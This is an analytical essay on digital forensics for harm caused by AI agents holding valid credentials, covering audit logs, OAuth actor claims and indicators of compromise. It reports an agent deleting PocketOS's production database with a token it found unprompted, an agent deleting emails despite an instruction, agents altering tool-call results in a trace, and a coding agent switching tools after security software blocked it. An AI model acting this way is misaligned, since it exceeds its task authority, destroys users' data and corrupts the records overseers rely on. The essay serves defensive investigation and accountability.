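# Why intrusion-oriented forensics misfires when an AI agent acts with legitimate credentials

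## What does intrusion-oriented forensics assume, and what is an agent's credential?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a case in which an AI agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. The agent had obtained that access legitimately.

Digital forensics means collecting, preserving and analysing data from computers to establish what happened on them. Much of it is intrusion-oriented, which means investigators start by assuming that someone unauthorised got in. They then look for how the intruder entered, what tools they left, how they spread to other machines and how they got out. This approach fits badly when an AI agent causes harm through an account that works as its owners designed it, because there may have been no break-in to reconstruct.

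### The sequence an investigator expects

The Cyber Kill Chain, set out by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, is the classic model of an intrusion. It has seven phases. The intruder researches the target (reconnaissance), then packages a remote-access program with an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw (weaponisation). An email attachment, a website or a USB stick carries the package to the victim (delivery), where the exploit runs (exploitation) and installs a backdoor on the machine (installation). The backdoor connects to a server the intruder controls (command and control). The intruder does not steal, alter or destroy anything until the seventh phase, "actions on objectives".

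Each phase tends to leave something behind, and the paper works through a real example. In March 2009 five people received an email with a PDF attached, apparently from someone at an American aeronautics institute. The security team at Lockheed Martin, the defence company where the three authors worked, found traces of six phases:

- the list of recipients, and a harmless document copied from the institute's website to serve as a decoy (reconnaissance);
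- a crude encryption scheme and its key (weaponisation);
- the sender's address and the network address behind it (delivery);
- code aimed at a known flaw in Adobe Acrobat (exploitation);
- the names of three files that the attachment would write to disk (installation);
- the address of the controlling server (command and control).

The seventh phase is blank because the team stopped the attack. About three weeks later, the same intruders came back with a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The team caught them because they had reused a network address and the backdoor. Because intruders repeat themselves, an investigator who has catalogued the traces of one attempt is well placed to recognise the next.

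The Kill Chain gives little detail on what happens once the intruder is inside. *Targeted attack life cycle*, a model from the incident-response company Mandiant, describes this stage more fully. The intruder establishes a foothold (lasting access), gains higher privileges, explores, and moves "laterally" from machine to machine before completing the mission, though Mandiant notes that not every attack follows this order exactly. The table below pairs a shortened version of these steps with the traces that investigators look for, most of them from the *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for federal agencies.

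| Step | What the intruder does | Typical traces |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sends a lure, or exploits a system that faces the internet | Phishing domains and addresses, malicious attachments, small control programs on a web server |
| Foothold | Installs a backdoor or another means of return | New scheduled tasks, changed registry keys, programs that start by themselves |
| Higher privileges | Harvests passwords or subverts the login system | Reads of the Windows process that holds login secrets |
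| Spread | Uses captured accounts to reach more machines | Accounts that do not match the applications in use, traffic between workstations |
| Theft or damage | Copies data out, or disrupts and destroys systems | Unfamiliar domains and network addresses in firewall logs, entries in audit logs |

Investigators call such traces indicators of compromise. They also use an anomaly baseline, a statistical description of normal activity, to find unusual activity.

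Hutchins and colleagues also supplied a rule for working backwards. A detection usually catches only one phase, and they wrote that analysts can assume from it that the earlier phases have already succeeded. Analysts then have to reconstruct those phases. The rule is sound against an outsider, who must get access before deleting a database, but it depends on the actor having started outside. An agent with a working account starts at the point an intruder reaches after six phases. Unless a real attacker is behind the agent, its first harmful act can be the first event in the chain, and a search for earlier phases will then find nothing. They also warned that analysts who use indicators without checking that they fit may end up applying them "to benign activity altogether".

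CISA's playbook has the same starting point. It lists ten questions for the investigator to answer, beginning with how the adversary gained initial access to the network and going on to exploited vulnerabilities, persistence, compromised accounts, lateral movement and stolen data. It lists "legitimate credentials" among the possible means of persistence, next to malware and remote tools, but as something an adversary has obtained.

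CISA wrote the playbook for malicious activity that could amount to a major incident, and expressly excluded incidents that responders believe to result "from unintentional behavior only". It also tells responders to rule out authorised activity first, such as an administrator updating software remotely. Responders must therefore separate malicious activity from authorised or accidental activity, which is handled outside the playbook. An agent incident is hard to classify this way because the activity has every technical mark of authorisation, the damage may be as bad as an attacker's, and nobody may know on the first day why it happened.

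### What an agent is and how it comes to hold a credential

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The model reaches databases, mailboxes and other tools through a host program. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The host program gives the model the task and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a query for all unpaid invoices. The host program executes the call and returns the result to the model, which can use it to choose the next step. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during a task, and a call that runs commands on a computer gives it nearly as much freedom as a person at the keyboard.

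This arrangement splits up roles that one person used to fill. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. The service's log may contain only the principal, meaning the account or identity used to make the request.

A credential is a password, key or token. It is valid if the receiving system accepts it as genuine, whoever presents it. Agents get credentials in several ways, and how an agent got its credential matters a good deal in a later investigation.

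In the simplest arrangement, the agent works within the user's own session. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for authorising agents, gives the example of an employee's assistant that inherits the employee's rights to documents. The assistant can open any document the employee can, and the log may look as if the employee opened it.

A user can explicitly delegate access to an agent by approving a request, after which an authorisation server issues the agent a token for certain kinds of action on the user's behalf. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, works this way. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), the token establishes, when issued, only that the client may act for that user on that resource. It does not determine which combinations of permitted actions are acceptable, or whether the agent's earlier actions should limit what it does next. For example, an agent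 permitted to read private files and send email can leak the files without exceeding either permission.

Agents also run on service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. Companies have long used them, but Surapani and colleagues observe that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance. An agent on the same account chooses its operations as it runs, so an investigator can infer rather little about the agent from the account's earlier activity.

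An agent can also use a key that it finds. Developers often leave access keys in configuration files, and an agent that can read files and run commands can put such a key into its own request. A static key of this kind is a bearer secret, which means that any program holding it can use it. The receiving service cannot distinguish the program the owner created the key for from any other program that presents it.

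Some designers want agents to hold no credentials at all. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, covers systems in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user approved a described operation, and carries out that operation itself. A custodian could also record what the user approved, which would be useful to an investigator.

### Valid, permitted, and still outside the task

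Suppose a manager asks an agent to email the quarterly report to the finance team, and gives it a token that covers sending email. The agent sends the report to every customer in the address book. The token is genuine, so the credential is valid. The agent also has permission, which is what the system technically lets the holder of a credential do, because the token covers sending email and no rule on the mail server restricts the recipients. But the manager meant the report to go only to the finance team, so the agent went outside its task authority, which is what the person or organisation that set the task meant it to do.

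Security engineers call the first two checks authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which establishes whether the rules allow it. The mail server performs both correctly, but it cannot perform the third because it never received the manager's sentence. Surapani and colleagues use almost this example, noting that a permission such as "email.send" contains nothing about the recipient, the content or the task.

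Permissions are broader than individual tasks require because enterprises grant them by role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of granting only what each task requires to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and says that enterprises settled for permissions by role because no one could reissue an employee's access for every new piece of work. It argues that this compromise is no longer necessary with agents, because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software could work out the necessary permissions at that moment and withhold the rest.

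If this works, much of the gap would close, since the permission would itself be a record of the task authority. There is reason to doubt that this will happen soon, because an instruction like "Triage these tickets" states a goal, and a person or program must still turn it into a list of allowed operations. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing the purpose a person approved in a form that a receiving service can enforce. The problem gets worse when one agent hands work to another. The first agent summarises the task, the second receives part of the summary, and the eventual tool call goes out under a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

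An investigator who applied CISA's questions to the emailed report would correctly find that no adversary gained access, nobody exploited a vulnerability to gain privileges, no account is compromised, and there is no backdoor. The investigator could then close the file as "no intrusion" while several hundred customers read the company's figures. Intrusion forensics tests whether the right party held the credential and whether anyone obtained permissions improperly. The manager and the agent's supplier are likely to argue instead about what the instruction was, whether it was clear, and why the agent departed from it.

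That argument needs different evidence, the agent trace, which records the agent's instructions, the material it read, its outputs, and its tool calls and their results. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into faults in the system's design, conditions in its surroundings, and errors such as misunderstanding a user's request, and an investigator needs the trace to choose among them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, hold that the existing standards for preserving and analysing evidence remain a good foundation but do not describe prompts, retrieved material or tool-call traces in any detail. They also cite Schneider and Breitinger's earlier formulation of the basic question, which is whether an AI system caused the event and, if so, what triggered the action.

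The trigger may be hostile. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) discusses attackers who manipulate what an agent reads, or exploit overly broad permissions, without compromising the agent itself. The system's permissions can formally authorise the resulting failure even though it violates what the organisation intended. Finding that an agent departed from its task authority therefore does not show whether the cause was an innocent mistake or an attack.

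Credentials can be legitimate to different degrees. A short-lived token issued to an agent for one task is fully legitimate. A standing service account is a little less so, because its owner approved a role rather than each job. An agent using a person's session borrows rights that the organisation granted to that person, perhaps without anyone deciding that software should have them. A key from a file is less legitimate still, because somebody issued it, but not to this agent or for this job. The agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, used such a key. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the key only to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the hosting provider honoured the request as it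 would any other.

The receiving system accepts all four, so its log of accepted requests will not show the difference. An investigator has to establish separately who issued the credential, to whom, for what purpose, and how the agent came to have it. If the credential is a key the agent found, the answer may look like the password harvesting in an intruder's third step, and an investigator could reasonably suspect a thief.

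## What do the records show when an agent does harm with a valid credential?

PocketOS and its hosting provider, Railway, have both published accounts of the deletion. Crane posted PocketOS's account on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion, and Abdelwahab gave Railway's on 28 April. Both accounts include the command that deleted the data, but neither includes the server's log or the agent's full session, so parts of the sequence are known only from the companies' statements.

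### The PocketOS deletion in order

The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that it was doing a routine task in staging, the environment where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane does not say which credentials were involved. The agent chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

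To do that, the agent needed a token for Railway's programming interface (API). It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway carried out the request immediately, and the volume turned out to hold the live production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and elsewhere calls it a nine-second API call, so the figure probably covers only the request, not the search for the token.

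If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, the owner would have had 48 hours to cancel, but the API had no such delay. Abdelwahab says Railway has since added one.

Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and he was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway restored the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact, according to statements from both men in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

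The two companies disagree about the backups. Crane wrote on the Saturday that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the deletion removed them too. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, and that Railway also keeps separate copies offsite for disasters. Crane may well have accurately described what he could see as a customer. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, which fits Crane's first post but conflicts with what both sides said later. An investigator who relied on what the customer could see that Saturday would have recorded a permanent loss.

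They also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token gives full control, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one happened to cover the whole account. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because they have different kinds of limits in mind. Railway's authentication guide describes tokens that reach a whole account, one workspace, or one environment in one project. These options limit where a token works, but Crane also wanted to limit what it could do there, so that a token for managing web domains could not delete a volume. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

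### What the server, the workstation and the agent trace could show

The provider's log is the most direct record of the damage. According to Railway's *Audit Logs*, each entry gives the event type, the time, the workspace, project and environment affected, the details of the change, and the actor. The actor can be a user, a Railway staff member or Railway's own automated system. Agents have no category, and Railway listed the same three categories in March 2026, before the deletion. The log therefore probably attributes the deletion to a PocketOS user, although the documentation does not cover how the log treats requests made with a token.

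The entries also expire. Railway keeps them for 48 hours on its cheapest plans, 30 days on the Pro plan and 18 months on the Enterprise plan. On the cheapest plans, the entry for a deletion on Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon.

On the workstation, an investigator would expect to find that Cursor opened a command shell, read a file and started curl. These programs are all legitimate, and a developer who uses Cursor may run the same combination every day. The incriminating detail is which file Cursor read, but computers do not normally record every file a program reads.

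Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company, which makes search and logging software, gave hundreds of developers an agent that could run commands on their laptops, then realised it had no record of what the agent had done. Its engineers wrote a 280-line script that runs through Cursor's hooks, which are points where the editor calls an outside program. Since May, the script has recorded over 13 million tool calls from more than 1,100 machines. Elastic can now find the machines where an agent read a .pem file, a common format for storing keys. If PocketOS had kept similar records, a search for the token's file would have connected the agent to the token.

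An investigator could not tell from either of these records why a credential mismatch led to a deletion. They would also need the agent trace, especially the error the agent encountered and anything the model wrote before it made the call.

Customers cannot count on the agent's maker to keep this material in its audit log. Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* describes an audit log for Enterprise customers that covers matters such as sign-ins, roles and settings, but not prompts or agent output. Cursor recommends hooks for recording those. One user complained on Cursor's forum, in *Platform-level audit trail for agent tool call proposals and user approval decisions*, that hooks miss both the tool calls an agent proposes and the user's decision to accept or reject them. Elastic's script shows that hooks can capture the calls, but it is more doubtful that they can capture the decisions. A record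 of those decisions could matter a great deal. Crane's complaint about a missing confirmation step concerns Railway's API, and he does not say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. If someone approved it, the explanation for the deletion would have to include that person.

Investigators also need to know which program wrote the trace, because an agent may be able to change the trace. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) cites an investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the investigators found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned. A trace is more trustworthy if the host program writes it to a place the agent cannot reach.

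The table below separates what the two companies published about PocketOS from what a reader has to infer.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Railway accepted a request that carried a genuine token | Abdelwahab states it |
| The token was in a file that the agent found | Crane and Abdelwahab both state it |
| The token gave access to the whole account | Abdelwahab states it |
| Railway's log attributes the deletion to a user | Inference from Railway's documentation |
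| Cursor opened a shell, which started curl | Inference from the printed command |
| The agent took the volume for a staging volume | The agent's own explanation, which Crane requested afterwards |
| Nobody planted an instruction in what the agent read | Inference from silence: neither account mentions one, and neither includes everything the agent read |

### Why the account in the log may not be the party that acted

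Suppose that Railway's log names a PocketOS developer as the principal for the deletion. Several different parties could have produced that entry:

- The developer could have typed the command.
- The agent could have sent it, which is what both companies say happened.
- Another agent could have sent it, either because it ran on the same machine or because the first agent had handed it part of the job.
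- Any other program running under the developer's account could have read the file and used the token. Malicious software packages searched developers' machines for such secrets in a 2025 attack that Ganesan (2026) describes in *Agent Authenticator*.
- An outsider with a copy of the token could have sent the request from anywhere.

A network address, if logged, may help identify an outsider. It will not distinguish the developer from the agents and other software on the developer's machine, because they share an address, an operating-system account and a token. Crane could blame the agent with some confidence because he had access to it and to the command it ran. Someone at Railway with only the server's log would have had much less reason to blame the agent.

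An invented example shows what is missing. Dana, a developer, lets a coding agent use her token, and the agent deletes a storage volume. The service records this:

```
time      2026-05-12 14:07:31
action    volume.delete
target    orders-production
sub       dana@example.com
result    accepted
```

Here "sub" is short for subject, the person whose authority the request relies on. The entry would be identical if Dana had deleted the volume herself. A better entry has one more line:

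```
time      2026-05-12 14:07:31
action    volume.delete
target    orders-production
sub       dana@example.com
act.sub   coding-agent-17
result    accepted
```

The extra line comes from the "act" (actor) claim, which *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines in its standard for OAuth token exchange. The agent's software sends an authorisation server Dana's token and proof of the agent's own identity. The server returns a new token that identifies Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor. The service that receives this token can then log both names, if its developers have built it to do so.

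The actor field shows the investigator that the request used a token issued to the agent, and whose trace to ask for. If every agent has its own identity, the field also distinguishes this agent from Dana's other agents.

The field doesn't show whether Dana asked for the deletion, or whether the agent was following an instruction on a web page it had read. It also doesn't prove that the request came from the agent's machine, because someone could have copied the agent's token. Ganesan points to DPoP, an existing extension that addresses this by tying a token to a secret key, so the token is useless without the key. The name "coding-agent-17" may also be ambiguous, since it could refer to one session, one installation or every copy of a product.

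The standard does not guarantee that the field will be there. It covers delegation, in which the token identifies both parties, and impersonation, in which the receiving service receives only the user's identity. Two companies could follow the standard and produce the two different entries above. When one agent passes work to another, the standard allows one "act" claim inside another but does not define how to check the whole chain.

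McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common format that would separately identify the registered software, the person who authorised the action and the actor, because current systems represent actors inconsistently. The proposal is an individual's draft, not yet a standard. Ganesan also notes that NIST, the US standards agency, has begun a project on identity for software and AI agents at its cybersecurity centre.

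A more basic limitation is that the "act" claim identifies agents only when they use the route engineers built for them. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token it had found, so no token exchange took place and no server could add an actor. Railway already had a route for agents, in which the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent receives a short-lived token. Abdelwahab says the agent bypassed protections of this kind by going directly to an older part of the API. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* that an agent needs its own account and audit trail. This is sensible, but an agent with its own account can still use somebody else's key if it finds one.

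When an agent makes a request with a key it has found, it is more useful to record which key it used. Lovable's *Audit logs*, the documentation of a service for building software with AI, describes entries that list an identifier for the access token next to the acting user. In the PocketOS case, such an identifier would have led investigators to the token for web domains, and then to the file that contained it. Webflow's *Workspace audit log event types*, from a website-building company, instead describes entries that list either a person or a token as the actor. Entries for a token don't include a user's email address, so an investigator would have to find out separately who had created the token and who had been using it.

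*Audit log events for agents*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, describes log fields that mark the actor as an AI agent, identify the agent's session, and name the person who started it. The session identifier is the most useful because it links the log entry to the agent trace. GitHub instructs customers to find these events by searching for Copilot, its own agent. Another company's agent using a developer's personal key would presumably still appear as the developer.

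### The OpenClaw email deletions

An actor field would have added little in another case from 2026. Hua and colleagues mention that an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for agents, mistakenly deleted emails belonging to an alignment director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The director attributed the deletion to a lost instruction.

An agent can lose an instruction without anyone deleting it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the host program may replace earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out a sentence such as "ask me before you delete anything", the model continues without that instruction. The user still remembers giving it and can probably see it on the screen.

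To test this explanation, an investigator would need the exact text that the host program sent to the model just before the first deletion. If the instruction is missing from that text, the director's explanation is plausible, and the fault lies at least partly in how the program shortened the conversation. If the instruction is there, the model received it and deleted the emails anyway. The email service's log can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it would contain the same authorised deletions in both.

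A saved conversation may not be enough to establish what a user had permitted. Hua and colleagues observe that many agents record permission only as part of ordinary conversation, not as a separate item of data. They built a system that checks recorded tool calls against fixed rules, such as a ban on destructive actions without permission, and tested it on three sets of benchmark tasks. It detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. After they changed the agents' software to record permissions and other security details explicitly, that figure rose to 79.8%, while the false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. The system still missed about a fifth of the runs with violations, and it covered only rules that a program can check, such as a ban on paying a particular account. In their example, someone would have to interpret a ban on paying "people I don't like".

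### How common the conditions are

Nobody has counted how often a log fails to distinguish an agent from its user. The available evidence concerns the conditions that make this likely. Ganesan examined five incidents from 2025 and 2026 involving coding agents or developers' credentials, and found four recurring failures:

- **Ambient bearer secrets:** the agent and other software on the machine can read the credentials, which then work from anywhere.
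- **In-agent controls:** the safeguards run inside the process they are supposed to restrain.
- **Over-broad scope:** the credentials permit far more than the task requires, and last far longer.
- **Missing attribution:** the service cannot tell the agent's actions from the user's, and no record ties an action to the person who authorised it.

Ganesan chose the incidents to illustrate different mechanisms, so they cannot show how common these failures are. Ganesan also proposes a remedy, a hardware-based way for agents to prove their identity, but has not yet built it.

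PocketOS fits the list of four failures well, though it was not one of Ganesan's five incidents. The token was in a readable file, the rule against destructive commands was text given to the model, and the token covered the whole account. Attribution was probably missing too, if Railway's log works as its documentation suggests. But all five of Ganesan's incidents involved malicious software or hostile text, and neither account of PocketOS mentions an attacker. Finding all four failures therefore shows an investigator that an attack was possible, but not whether one took place.

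Ganesan cites a survey of 5,205 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each server is a program that gives agents tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. According to the survey, 88% of the servers require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. A personal access token carries a particular user's access, so a service that receives one will tend to attribute the request to that user.

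The figures come from Astrix, a company that sells security products for credentials of this kind. Its researchers collected 5,205 software projects from GitHub and had a language model read each project's README file, the introduction that developers write for users, but did not examine the code (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*). About 30% of the projects were not real MCP servers, which would leave roughly 3,640. Skverer also estimates that the sample covers about 19% of some 20,000 servers, or 3,800. The figure of 5,205 therefore seems to count all the projects collected, of which probably about 3,700 were actual servers.

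The model could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of the servers, and Skverer thinks it probably wrongly classed some servers as needing credentials. The percentages for unidentified servers, static keys and OAuth add up to almost exactly 88%, so all of these figures appear to be shares of the same total. Among servers whose type the model could identify, about 86% used static credentials. That number is uncertain, but on these figures static credentials would still be more common than OAuth even if every unidentified server used OAuth.

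Newer studies tested running servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 servers that agents reach over the internet. Of these, 30.45% used OAuth, 29% used static tokens or keys, and 40.55% required no authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) covers 414 internet-facing servers, of which 380 lacked OAuth.

The difference between 8.5% and 30.45% isn't evidence of a year's progress, because the figures come from studies of different credentials. Skverer's survey mainly concerns the credentials a server needs for the services behind it, while the newer studies concern what an agent must present to the server itself. A server could require each user to log in through OAuth and then contact a database with one static key shared by all users. The database's log would then show the same principal for every user and every agent.

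Servers that require no authentication leave investigators even less evidence, because a request doesn't have to include an identity that could be logged. *Exposed by Design* reports that, across a pool of 640 servers, 687 tools advertised the ability to run operating-system commands and required no authentication. If an agent did damage through one of these tools, the investigator might have little more than a network address and a time.

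## Why do indicators of compromise fail to explain these incidents?

Indicators of compromise are traces that investigators associate with an attacker, and they usually come from earlier attacks. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains how defenders use them. It is also called RFC 9424 and is an informational paper from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Its examples include the network address of an attacker's server and the hash of a malicious file, a short string computed from the file's contents.

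Defenders extract indicators from an attack, judge how reliable they are and share them. Other organisations load them into firewalls and antivirus software to block the next attempt. They can also search stored records, such as domain name lookups or hashes of email attachments, for signs that the same attacker has already been there. This search, called a sweep, works only if the records still exist and the intruder hasn't altered them.

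The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its industry partners compiled a list of indicators of compromise for APT33, a hacking group that industry analysts consider state-sponsored. It contained nine hashes and email subject lines, five network addresses and seven domain names. If an organisation checked its systems against the list, a match would suggest that APT33 had targeted it. If nothing matched, the organisation would learn little about other attackers and nothing about its own employees or agents.

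### The Pyramid of Pain

*The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013) ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change once defenders start to block them. Bianco had noticed defenders loading a long published list of one group's domain names into their tools while paying little attention to information about how the group's software behaved. An attacker can replace a domain name in a day or two, but changing working habits takes much longer.

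The table below lists his six levels, starting with the easiest to change. The last column applies them to the PocketOS deletion, as far as the published accounts allow.

| Level | What the attacker must do to change it | What the PocketOS deletion offers |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Alter any part of the file | Hashes of Cursor and curl, both legitimate programs |
| Network addresses | Switch to another server or proxy | The addresses of a PocketOS machine and of Railway |
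| Domain names | Register a new name | Railway's own domain |
| Network and host artefacts | Reconfigure or rebuild the tools | A request containing "volumeDelete" |
| Tools | Find or write replacements, and learn to use them | Cursor and curl |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way of working | Finding a key in a file and using it |

An agent that isn't attacking anyone has no reason to disguise its hashes or addresses, so the ranking by difficulty has little bearing on it. Paine and colleagues also rank indicators by precision, which matters more here and decreases towards the top of the pyramid. A hash identifies one file, with practically no false matches, while a description of a tool or technique can also fit harmless software.

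In the PocketOS case, only the bottom row of the table looks much like an attack. A sweep for hashes, addresses and domain names would probably find nothing, but a search for techniques might find the agent reading the key.

### What a clean sweep shows

Bianco writes that the tools on his list are mostly things attackers "bring with them", not software already on the computer. The PocketOS agent brought no tools, and although an investigator could add curl's hash to the sweep, it would match every machine with the same version of curl.

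Paine and colleagues use the term "dual use" for indicators that can come from either an attack or legitimate work, such as a remote administration tool that both attackers and support staff use. They recommend checking the context, such as whether the person using the tool works in support and whether it is during working hours. This helps with a thief who logs in at night from an unfamiliar account. But an agent may work on the right developer's machine, under the right account, on a weekday afternoon. To explain what the agent did, investigators also need to know its task, which a list of indicators doesn't contain.

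Investigators can use a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a sweep that finds no indicators of compromise favors one explanation over another. The ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favors neither explanation. Investigators multiply their prior odds between the two explanations by the ratio to get the updated odds.

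Suppose someone or something has deleted a company's customer database with a valid token. The investigator considers three explanations and estimates how probable each one is before a sweep for indicators of compromise, and how often the sweep would come back clean if that explanation were true. Malware usually leaves something to find, but it may be too new to appear on any list, or the intruder may have erased the records. In a 2026 case from Huntress' *Codex Red*, an attacker wiped more than 40 log files.

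The sweep finds nothing.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a clean sweep | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder with malware | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Intruder with only a stolen credential | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 35% |
| Agent acting by itself | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 55% |

The products add up to 0.515, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of the malware explanation falls from 50% to about 10%, so the sweep was worth doing. The probability of the agent explanation rises from 30% to 55%, which could look like evidence against the agent.

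Almost all of that rise comes from malware becoming much less likely. The likelihood ratio between the agent and the thief with a stolen credential is 0.95 divided by 0.9, or 1.06, so the sweep moves the odds between them from 3:2 to 3.2:2. The agent leads only because the investigator thought it more probable before the sweep. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the same clean sweep would leave the thief ahead by 53% to 37%.

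All three explanations also begin with a deleted database. "No indicators found" therefore can't mean "no incident".

The figure of 0.95 assumes a sweep for hashes, addresses and similar items. Suppose the investigator also searches the developer's machine for suspicious behaviour, such as a program reading stored keys. An agent's normal work can include that, so the probability of a clean result if the agent was responsible might drop to 0.5. The wider search would be no more likely to detect a thief using the token from another computer. If the other figures stay the same, a clean sweep now makes the thief the most probable explanation, at 47%, with the agent at 39%. An investigator therefore needs to know what the sweep searched for before interpreting its result.

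### When ordinary agent work sets off the alarms

A sweep or a security product can also return many hits when nobody has broken in. Many endpoint security products, which monitor individual computers, have rules for behaviour typical of attacks, so they can stop an intruder whose files nobody has seen before. Coding agents now trigger the same rules.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers actions by coding agents that the company's software blocked on Windows machines during one week in June 2026. Counted by machine, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the blocks, and rules against suspicious ways of running code for 28.8%. Sophos does not give the number of machines and describes the study as a short first look. The Hacker News (2026) notes that defenders have long treated several of these actions, such as decrypting a browser's saved credentials,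 as strong signs of an attack.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) covers about 16.9 million alerts from customers of the security company Intezer, of which some 73,000 involved AI tools. Users have also reported individual cases in forum posts. *FP* (short for "false positive"), on the security company Rapid7's forum, concerns an alert about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and *False Positive*, on Google's developer forum, concerns Google's Antigravity agent.

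| Software | What it was doing | Alert or block | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with GStack, an add-on | Decrypting browser data to automate a browsing session | Blocked as credential access | Sophos |
| Cursor | Writing a script to the Windows startup folder | Blocked as persistence, meaning an attempt to stay on the machine | Sophos |
| Installer for Claude's desktop application | Installing the application | "Ransomware Operations detected" | Fishbein |
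| OpenAI's Codex | Finding a free port on the same machine and starting a Python script | "PowerShell created possible reverse TCP shell" | Fishbein |
| Claude Code | Checking whether Python was installed | High-priority alert for disguised commands | *FP* |
| Antigravity | Starting up | Blocked as ransomware by SentinelOne | *False Positive* |

The last two rows are based on users' descriptions. In another report, *Antivirus (Bitdefender) flags posttool validate and telemetry*, Bitdefender flagged two scripts that Cursor's agent ran. A reply on Cursor's forum called the scripts legitimate parts of a plugin and described such alerts as a known issue.

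One of Sophos' examples also complicates the Pyramid of Pain. Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website using certutil, a Windows certificate manager that attackers often use for downloads. Sophos' software blocked it. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to another built-in program, bitsadmin, which the software also blocked. Bianco expected an attacker who lost a tool to look for a new one, but here an agent did so within minutes to install ordinary software.

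Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as legitimate activity, 5.8% as risky behaviour without an attacker, and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks. Fishbein attributed the real attacks to phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, and found no compromise caused by an organisation's own agent.

These figures show that a typical alert about a coding agent is a poor reason to suspect an intruder. The sample contains only activity that set off an alert, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents cause harm. A deletion sent to a hosting provider with a valid token, for example, might not set off an alert. Intezer also classified the alerts itself, and nobody outside the company has checked the results.

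Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* gives a much lower share of false alarms. Its analysts reviewed 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that colleagues had tagged as involving AI. They found that 34 were real attacks, 25 were false alarms set off by harmless developer tools, and the other 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Staff had already opened all of these cases, whereas Fishbein counted every alert, including those software closed automatically. Most of the attacks Sophos confirmed involved fake AI software, and conventional detection methods worked well against them.

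Suppose a rule that flags reads of stored keys fires in 60% of credential thefts and on 1% of a developer's normal working days. A hit then has a likelihood ratio of 60 in favour of theft. If the developer starts using an agent that triggers the rule on 30% of normal days, the ratio drops to 2. The rule still detects thefts as often as before, but a hit is now much weaker evidence of theft.

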